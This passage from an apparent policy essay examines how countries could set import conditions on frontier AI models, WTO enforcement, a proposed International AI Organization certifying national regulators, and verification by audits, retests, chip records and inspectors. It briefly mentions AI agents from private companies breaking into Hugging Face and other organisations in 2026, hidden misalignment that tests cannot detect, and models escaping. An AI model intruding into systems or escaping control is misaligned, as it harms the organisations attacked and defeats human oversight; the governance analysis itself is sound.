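The clauses are therefore a much smaller obstacle than developers might suggest. A regulator that relied on tests through an API would rarely need the code. The law should still let it inspect code in cases such as the Hugging Face attack, where investigators might need to see how a developer had built its test environment and monitoring tools.

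### Two drafts of one condition

Suppose a country wants to keep out models that readily help people make biological weapons. Its first draft might read:

> From 1 March 2027, no frontier model from the United States or China may be offered here unless the developer's government has adopted our AI Safety Act and the developer has installed the approved request filter. Developers must deposit their source code. Developers from partner countries have until 2030. Domestic developers are exempt.

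This draft would probably fail for the same reasons as the original turtle ban. It requires foreign governments to copy a law and developers to copy a method. It would bar an American model that met every safety requirement because Congress had not passed the right act, just as American officials refused shrimp caught with the right device. The longer deadline for partner countries and the exemption for domestic developers would make the discrimination obvious, and its demand for source code could violate a separate trade agreement.

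A second draft could pursue the same aim:

> From 1 March 2028, no one may offer a frontier model here, wherever it was developed, unless evidence shows that its safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to obtain prohibited biological instructions. The developer may use our test, another test of comparable effectiveness, or the findings of a foreign regulator whose oversight is comparably effective. The regulator must explain any refusal, say how to correct the problem, and allow an appeal. It may demand source code only for a specific investigation.

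This draft sets a required result, which developers could meet in different ways. One might use a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, another might train the model to refuse, and a third might remove the relevant material from the training data. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. Requiring this of every developer, domestic or foreign, would also satisfy the argument for testing American and Chinese models equally.

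A developer could apply even if its own government had no AI law, so it would not be rejected because of its government's rules, as the shrimp were. Before the deadline, the country imposing the condition should also offer talks on common tests to every government whose developers are affected, and put comparable effort into each set of talks.

The second draft could still be challenged over open-weight models. Their developers might have to show that the models are safe without safeguards, and China, whose developers publish more of their best models, could complain that this condition works against it in practice. The importing country would have a better defence if it applied the rule equally to American open-weight models and let supervised cloud companies host any models that failed the test.

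A condition on hidden misalignment would be much harder to write this way. Regulators can count successful requests for dangerous instructions, but no current test can verify that a model has no hidden aims. Without a result to measure, officials would probably compare the developer's procedures with their own preferred ones. Such a condition would be safer if it accepted several kinds of evidence, such as an external evaluator's opinion or records of monitoring inside the company.

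### How far WTO rulings can be enforced

Only governments can bring cases to the WTO, so Anthropic or Moonshot would have to persuade its own government to bring one. Even a final ruling can't force a country to repeal its law. If the country keeps the law, the government that won can ask for permission to impose trade restrictions that do similar damage.

Since December 2019, many cases have not been able to reach a final ruling. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until it had too few members to hear appeals, and governments had still not filled the seats by the end of 2025. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

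Some governments have agreed to use arbitration instead in disputes with one another. They include the EU, China, Japan and, since 2025, the United Kingdom, but not the United States. China could therefore obtain a binding decision against a British or European AI condition, while a case brought by the United States could stall if the importing country appealed. The United States would be more likely to threaten tariffs without waiting for a ruling.

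A country's own courts may constrain its AI regulator more than the WTO does. American courts and court settlements set the deadlines for the marine mammal rule and then paused part of it, without any WTO ruling.

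## Certifying countries instead of models: proposals for an international AI regime

If importing countries each set their own conditions for AI, each has to judge the same few governments, mainly those of the United States and China. An international body could make those judgments once for all of them. Trager and colleagues proposed such a body in 2023. In autumn 2026, a group of governments began calling for an institution with some of the same functions, but they have not created one.

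### The proposed International AI Organization

Under the plan, governments would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards for supervising AI and certify the countries that meet them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, each country's own regulator would oversee developers. The IAIO would check whether the country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them.

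Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which a certified country would have to license:

- frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for its top class;
- the companies that train such models; and
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips.

A developer would have to describe its training method, data and hardware to the regulator before building a model. A data centre could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models. The regulator could then compare the developer's account with the data centre's.

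A country without enough specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though its own government would still impose any penalties. Outside monitoring might also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, compared the agency's inspectors to a lift company's. People would trust a lift less if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

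#### Import bans

Members would allow the import or sale of AI products only if all the AI in their supply chains came from certified countries. The rule would cover much more than models. For example, if a carmaker in a certified country used an uncertified country's model to design its brakes, other members would have to refuse the cars.

Such a broad ban would give countries with no AI industry a reason to care about certification, because their factories export goods too. But it would be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from a car which model helped to design it, and members would have to depend on manufacturers' declarations. Banning only the models would be simpler, although people could still download open weights. Either ban would shut out careful developers because of their governments' failings, much as the first American ban on shrimp imports to protect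 sea turtles shut out even shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices.

#### Chip exports

Members could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. This part of the plan is optional, and members could still refuse exports to certified countries for other reasons. Countries that control exports of missile and chemical weapons technology already tell one another about sensitive sales, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply buy from another.

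For most importing countries, access to chips would be a stronger incentive to join than access to foreign markets. A country with no frontier developer has no models to sell abroad, but it probably wants data centres. However, American companies design most of the leading chips, so the incentive would be weak if the United States stayed out of the regime.

#### Why members would enforce the bans

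Governments often agree to punish any country that breaks a treaty but then don't. The country that imposes a punishment loses trade, while all the members share the benefit, so each would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that let in products from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate.

Suppose that barring an uncertified supplier would cost a member $300 million a year and bring safety benefits it values at $50 million. With no penalty for ignoring the rule, the member would be $250 million better off doing so. But if it would also lose its certificate, and therefore $1 billion a year from trade with the other members, it should enforce the ban. The other members would cut it off for the same reason, to protect their own certificates. Enforcement would therefore not need the coordination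 among governments that it normally does, and would fail only if members acted together to avoid it.

The incentive depends on the size of the group. If one large market accounted for 80% of that $1 billion and left the agreement, the member would have only $200 million to lose and would do better to ignore the rule. If it left too, the next country would have a weaker incentive to stay. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could start such a cascade, and that the stricter agreement would be harder for governments to launch. They reply that a similar requirement has worked well for some international shipping rules.

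### What happens to countries on a financial blacklist

The plan borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The FATF assesses a country's laws and, separately, whether its authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. A country with good laws can therefore still do badly if nobody enforces them. The IAIO would probably assess outcomes too. One might be that the regulator learns of serious AI incidents within days, which an assessor couldn't tell from reading the law.

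Countries with serious weaknesses go on the FATF's "grey list" while they correct them, and the worst go on a "black list", where Iran and North Korea have been for years. The FATF can't fine anyone. The lists work mainly because foreign banks treat customers in those countries as riskier and either ask them more questions or turn them away.

Two studies estimate the cost. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that the number of payments listed countries received from abroad fell by up to about 10%, while the number they sent did not change. The first estimate is surprisingly large, and some of it may reflect other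 problems that listed countries often have and that frighten investors. But both studies, using different data, found that inflows fell.

Governments do respond to being listed. The United Arab Emirates left the grey list in February 2024 after almost two years. Türkiye left in June 2024 and South Africa in October 2025, each after 32 months, slightly longer than Mexico spent in the FAA's lower category. Neither study shows that listing reduces money laundering.

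The IAIO would name the countries that pass and shut out all others, whereas the FATF names those that fail, so unassessed countries can keep trading. If the IAIO's bans began on the day it opened, every country would be uncertified. Members would therefore need a transition of several years, or a list of failures to use in the meantime.

AI also has no close equivalent to the banks, which avoid listed countries because their own regulators punish them for handling illicit money. Cloud companies and insurers could play a similar role, but only if governments made them liable for dealing with developers from countries with poor oversight.

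### How far governments accept one another's tests

Governments are unlikely to go straight from having no agreement to accepting everything a foreign regulator approves. They can build up to it through the steps in the table, each of which requires more trust than the one above it.

| What governments share or accept | What this involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Agreeing on how to test a model | Under way among several institutes |
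| Joint tests | Testing the same model together | Done occasionally |
| Results | Using another country's findings as information | Some exchanges, and a promise of more |
| Another country's tests | Using a foreign test in place of one's own | No known case for frontier models |
| Another country's oversight | Admitting whatever models the foreign regulator admits | No known case for frontier models |

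Britain's AISI has done much of the work on methods. In April 2026, ministers said the institute would publish best practice on evaluations at a July meeting of its counterparts, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May, it agreed with the Australian institute to exchange information on frontier model capabilities, evaluation practice and research findings, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

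Joint tests began in late 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025, institutes from several countries ran a joint exercise on AI agents, mainly to work out how to test them. Nobody used that exercise to decide whether a model could go on sale.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November 2026, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The signatories include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not the United States, China or Google. The declaration has no deadline, and governments are most likely to classify as sensitive the results that matter most for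 safety, such as a working way around a model's safeguards.

Britain and Canada went slightly further on paper in October, when they agreed to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of security practices and to explore coordinated evaluations (text in *Great Britain*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026). Neither has yet agreed to accept the other's tests.

Even the existing cooperation depends on Washington. In September, the Armenian site mitk.am reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers established that they posed no threat to US systems. *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If the first report is right, developers were not free to share new models with foreign governments.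 AISI tested pre-release versions of later American models that autumn, so the restriction was either temporary or conditional.

#### What mutual recognition would save, and what it would risk

Electrical equipment shows how mutual recognition can work. Under a scheme run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, testing bodies review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another has already done.

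The savings for AI could be large. If 20 countries each tested the same 15 new models a year, they would need 300 evaluations. If they divided the models among themselves and accepted one another's results, they would need 15. But a single bad evaluation would then let a dangerous model into 20 markets. The countries could limit this risk by having a second institute repeat the tests of the most capable models, which would still take far fewer than 300 evaluations.

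Governments that disagree about acceptable risk could still share most of the technical work, because one country can accept another's test results without accepting the decision based on them. Suppose Canadian evaluators find that a model's safeguards fail in 1 of every 2,000 attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon. Using that same measurement, Canada might allow one failure in 1,000 and admit the model, while Britain might allow only one in 10,000 and refuse it.

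### How one government could check another's oversight

Accepting another country's whole system requires a way to check that it works. The main methods all have gaps, which is a reason to combine them.

| Method | What it can establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the regulator | Legal powers, staff, budget and past decisions | Political pressure, or a visit staged for the auditors |
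| Repeat tests on a sample of models | Whether the regulator's results hold up | Models outside the sample, and faults no test can find |
| Checks on computing use | Whether someone may be training a large undeclared model | Dangerous models that need little computing, and what any model does |
| Inspectors at laboratories and data centres | Whether declared sites match their descriptions | Undeclared sites and copied weights |

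#### Audits

An auditor could ask to see the regulator's complete files on its five most recent decisions, including the advice it rejected. This would reveal more than an interview, because officials can prepare for questions but can't easily rewrite old correspondence. The auditor should also check whether the regulator has ever refused a model. A regulator that has approved every model may be unable to refuse one, though it may also have had only good ones to consider.

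#### Repeat tests

Suppose a country approved 40 models in a year and 4 of them should have failed. If a foreign institute retested 5 models chosen at random, it would have a 57% chance of missing all 4. With 10 models the chance would fall to 30%, and with 20 models to about 5%. To be fairly sure of finding a bad approval, the institute would have to retest half the models, which would use up most of the savings from recognition.

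Retesting the most capable models, or those with surprisingly good results, would be much more efficient than retesting a random sample. It still wouldn't reveal hidden misalignment, because the second institute's tests have the same limits as the first's.

#### Checks on computing

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes many chips running for a long time. Trager and colleagues suggest that data centres should account for all the chips they buy, and that an international registry should record who owns each chip. An auditor could compare the registry with chipmakers' sales to look for missing chips.

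The threshold of 1,000 chips shows how hard it is to set the rules. An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A data centre with 1,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, nearly ten months to reach 10²⁵ and eight years to reach 10²⁶. An unreported site just below the threshold could therefore train a model in the EU's top class within a year, but not one of the leading models of 2026. Ten such sites working together could reach 10²⁶ in under ten months, and newer chips would be faster. Trager and colleagues suggest basing the limit on total computing power instead of the number of chips, and watching for developers that split a training run among several sites.

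Computing records also give little information about how dangerous a model is. A company can train a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, or remove the safeguards from a published model, using too little computing power for anyone to notice.

#### Inspectors

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and other leaders want an institution that he has compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison has a serious weakness because IAEA inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would be most useful in the two countries with the strongest models, which correspond to the nuclear-armed states that the treaty exempts from these inspections.

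Nuclear material is also easier to track than software. The compressed weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could examine a data centre's machines and logs and still not know whether somebody had taken a copy of the weights elsewhere.

#### Trade secrets

All these checks could expose a developer's methods to its competitors or a rival government. The plan guards against this mainly by leaving the close supervision of companies to their own governments, so that international staff see the regulator's work and not the developer's code. For the remaining secrets, Trager and colleagues point to how the IAEA handles intelligence reports from its members. Only a few staff who have signed confidentiality agreements can see the reports, and the agency punishes leaks and allows private briefings for its director.

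A government could also recommend a safety standard without explaining the research behind it. Other members might well distrust a standard whose basis they couldn't examine, particularly if it suited the recommending country's companies. An auditor who can't see a developer's evidence has to rely on the national regulator's account of it, so stronger protection for secrets makes the certificate less informative. METR faced a milder version of this problem when Anthropic redacted evidence from its published study.

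### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reach certain levels of capability.

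The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). As importers, the signatories could make testing mandatory in their own markets without waiting for the UN. The statement doesn't commit them to do so or propose import bans or any other penalty for countries that stay out.

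#### Canada's technology stability board

Canada wants a "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they do what they are supposed to do (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). That would be a more direct role than the Financial Stability Board's, which doesn't include approving banks' products.

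The board doesn't exist yet. On 3 December, Solomon said the need for it had become more urgent but did not confirm that anyone would set it up, according to Global News (2026). The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back it, as Uuk reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, according to the Canadian summary, which includes no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

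A board that could only make recommendations would still have work to do. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models (Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*). But such a board's recommendations would keep an unsafe model off the market only if members agreed to act on them.

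#### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the September statement. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought this was partly because AISI has special access to American models, which gives the government a reason to align with Washington. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Jones nevertheless wanted Britain to sign and then help negotiate terms with the United States. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration.

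Britain hopes the G20 will adopt its proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, during the British presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

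The government hasn't said whether the compact would be a binding convention or a political declaration. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, from enikos.gr, relays a Politico report that few people know what form it will take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. A senior figure familiar with the discussions suggested something closer to a coalition of the willing.

#### American opposition

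The day after the leaders published their statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The administration had already promoted an alternative, the nonbinding, American-drafted Carolina Principles, which the G20 countries endorsed earlier in September. The principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

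Canada, Germany and Australia supported a recommendation against new AI regulators and, within weeks, a request that the UN consider an international one. The two may not strictly conflict, but they suggest that a signature on a non-binding text is poor evidence of what a government will do.

The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, and hopes the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections will help. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees a chance to discuss the agreement with Congress but expects this to take time. Congress could pass laws on testing and incident reports, though probably not over a presidential veto, and it can't negotiate an international agreement in the president's place.

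### Can certification work without an agreed standard?

Unlike aviation, AI has no agreed international rules against which to rate governments. Trager and colleagues answer that governments could agree on the organization's structure first, within six months of a summit, and develop the standards separately. That risks producing a certificate that means little, which a government could present as proof of safety long before anyone had decided what to test.

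It would be better to start with standards for governments than with standards for models, because they are easier to write. Nobody can yet verify that a model has no hidden misalignment, but an auditor can find out whether a regulator has the power to demand access, receive incident reports and stop a release. The EU would pass most of a test like this. Britain would fail, and the United States probably would too, since both rely on voluntary testing.

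Certifying only countries that met the standard would therefore have excluded most of the world's leading models in 2026, and few importing countries would have accepted that. The first certificates would probably have to be provisional, with a deadline for the government to acquire the missing powers. If it missed the deadline, members could refuse new models from its developers, much as the FAA freezes new flights.

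#### Capture by powerful members

The countries with the strongest AI companies would want the most influence over the standards, and could use it to protect those companies. Leaving them out would be worse, since the organization exists largely to check how well they supervise their developers. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does, while keeping places for others. Weaker members could also misuse the organization's inspections to learn technical secrets.

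Voting rules can reduce these risks but not remove them. Publishing each audit, with the reasons for the decision, would probably help more, because everyone could then see a lenient rating of a powerful country. Importing countries could also keep the right to refuse a model from a certified country if they had evidence of a specific danger.

#### Secret and military development

The plan covers only civilian AI, which it defines as everything except AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could therefore move a risky project into a military programme and keep its certificate.

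Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, that serious risks will probably arise there first, and that civilian rules would be good practice for later military agreements. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations support the second point, since the agents responsible belonged to private companies running their own tests. But a military model could also escape or leak, and the certificate would offer no assurance about it.

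Chip records could narrow this gap slightly. If a country had bought five million advanced chips and its civilian data centres accounted for four million, its secret programmes could have at most one million, not counting any it had smuggled in or secretly made. That would set an upper limit on the computing power available to those programmes without revealing what the military was doing with it. Governments might refuse to disclose even the total.

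#### Delay and defection

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws now, including those against computer hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This is a good argument against waiting, but countries can enforce their laws while they negotiate. Enforcement might help the negotiations, because developers that already face several national regimes have more reason to want a common one.

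In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that governments can act quickly in a crisis, citing the creation of the FATF. As a warning, the article adds that more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, but the effort unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States.

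A smaller club could start without the United States or China. Trager and colleagues expect that like-minded countries could set up a club faster and would share information more freely, though other governments would have less reason to respect its rules. The club could not simply bar models from every country that refused certification, because its members would lose access to nearly all frontier models. Its members could instead agree on common tests, accept one another's results and apply the same conditions directly to American and Chinese developers. Certification would then be an easier route for developers whose governments joined, while other developers would have to submit each model for testing.
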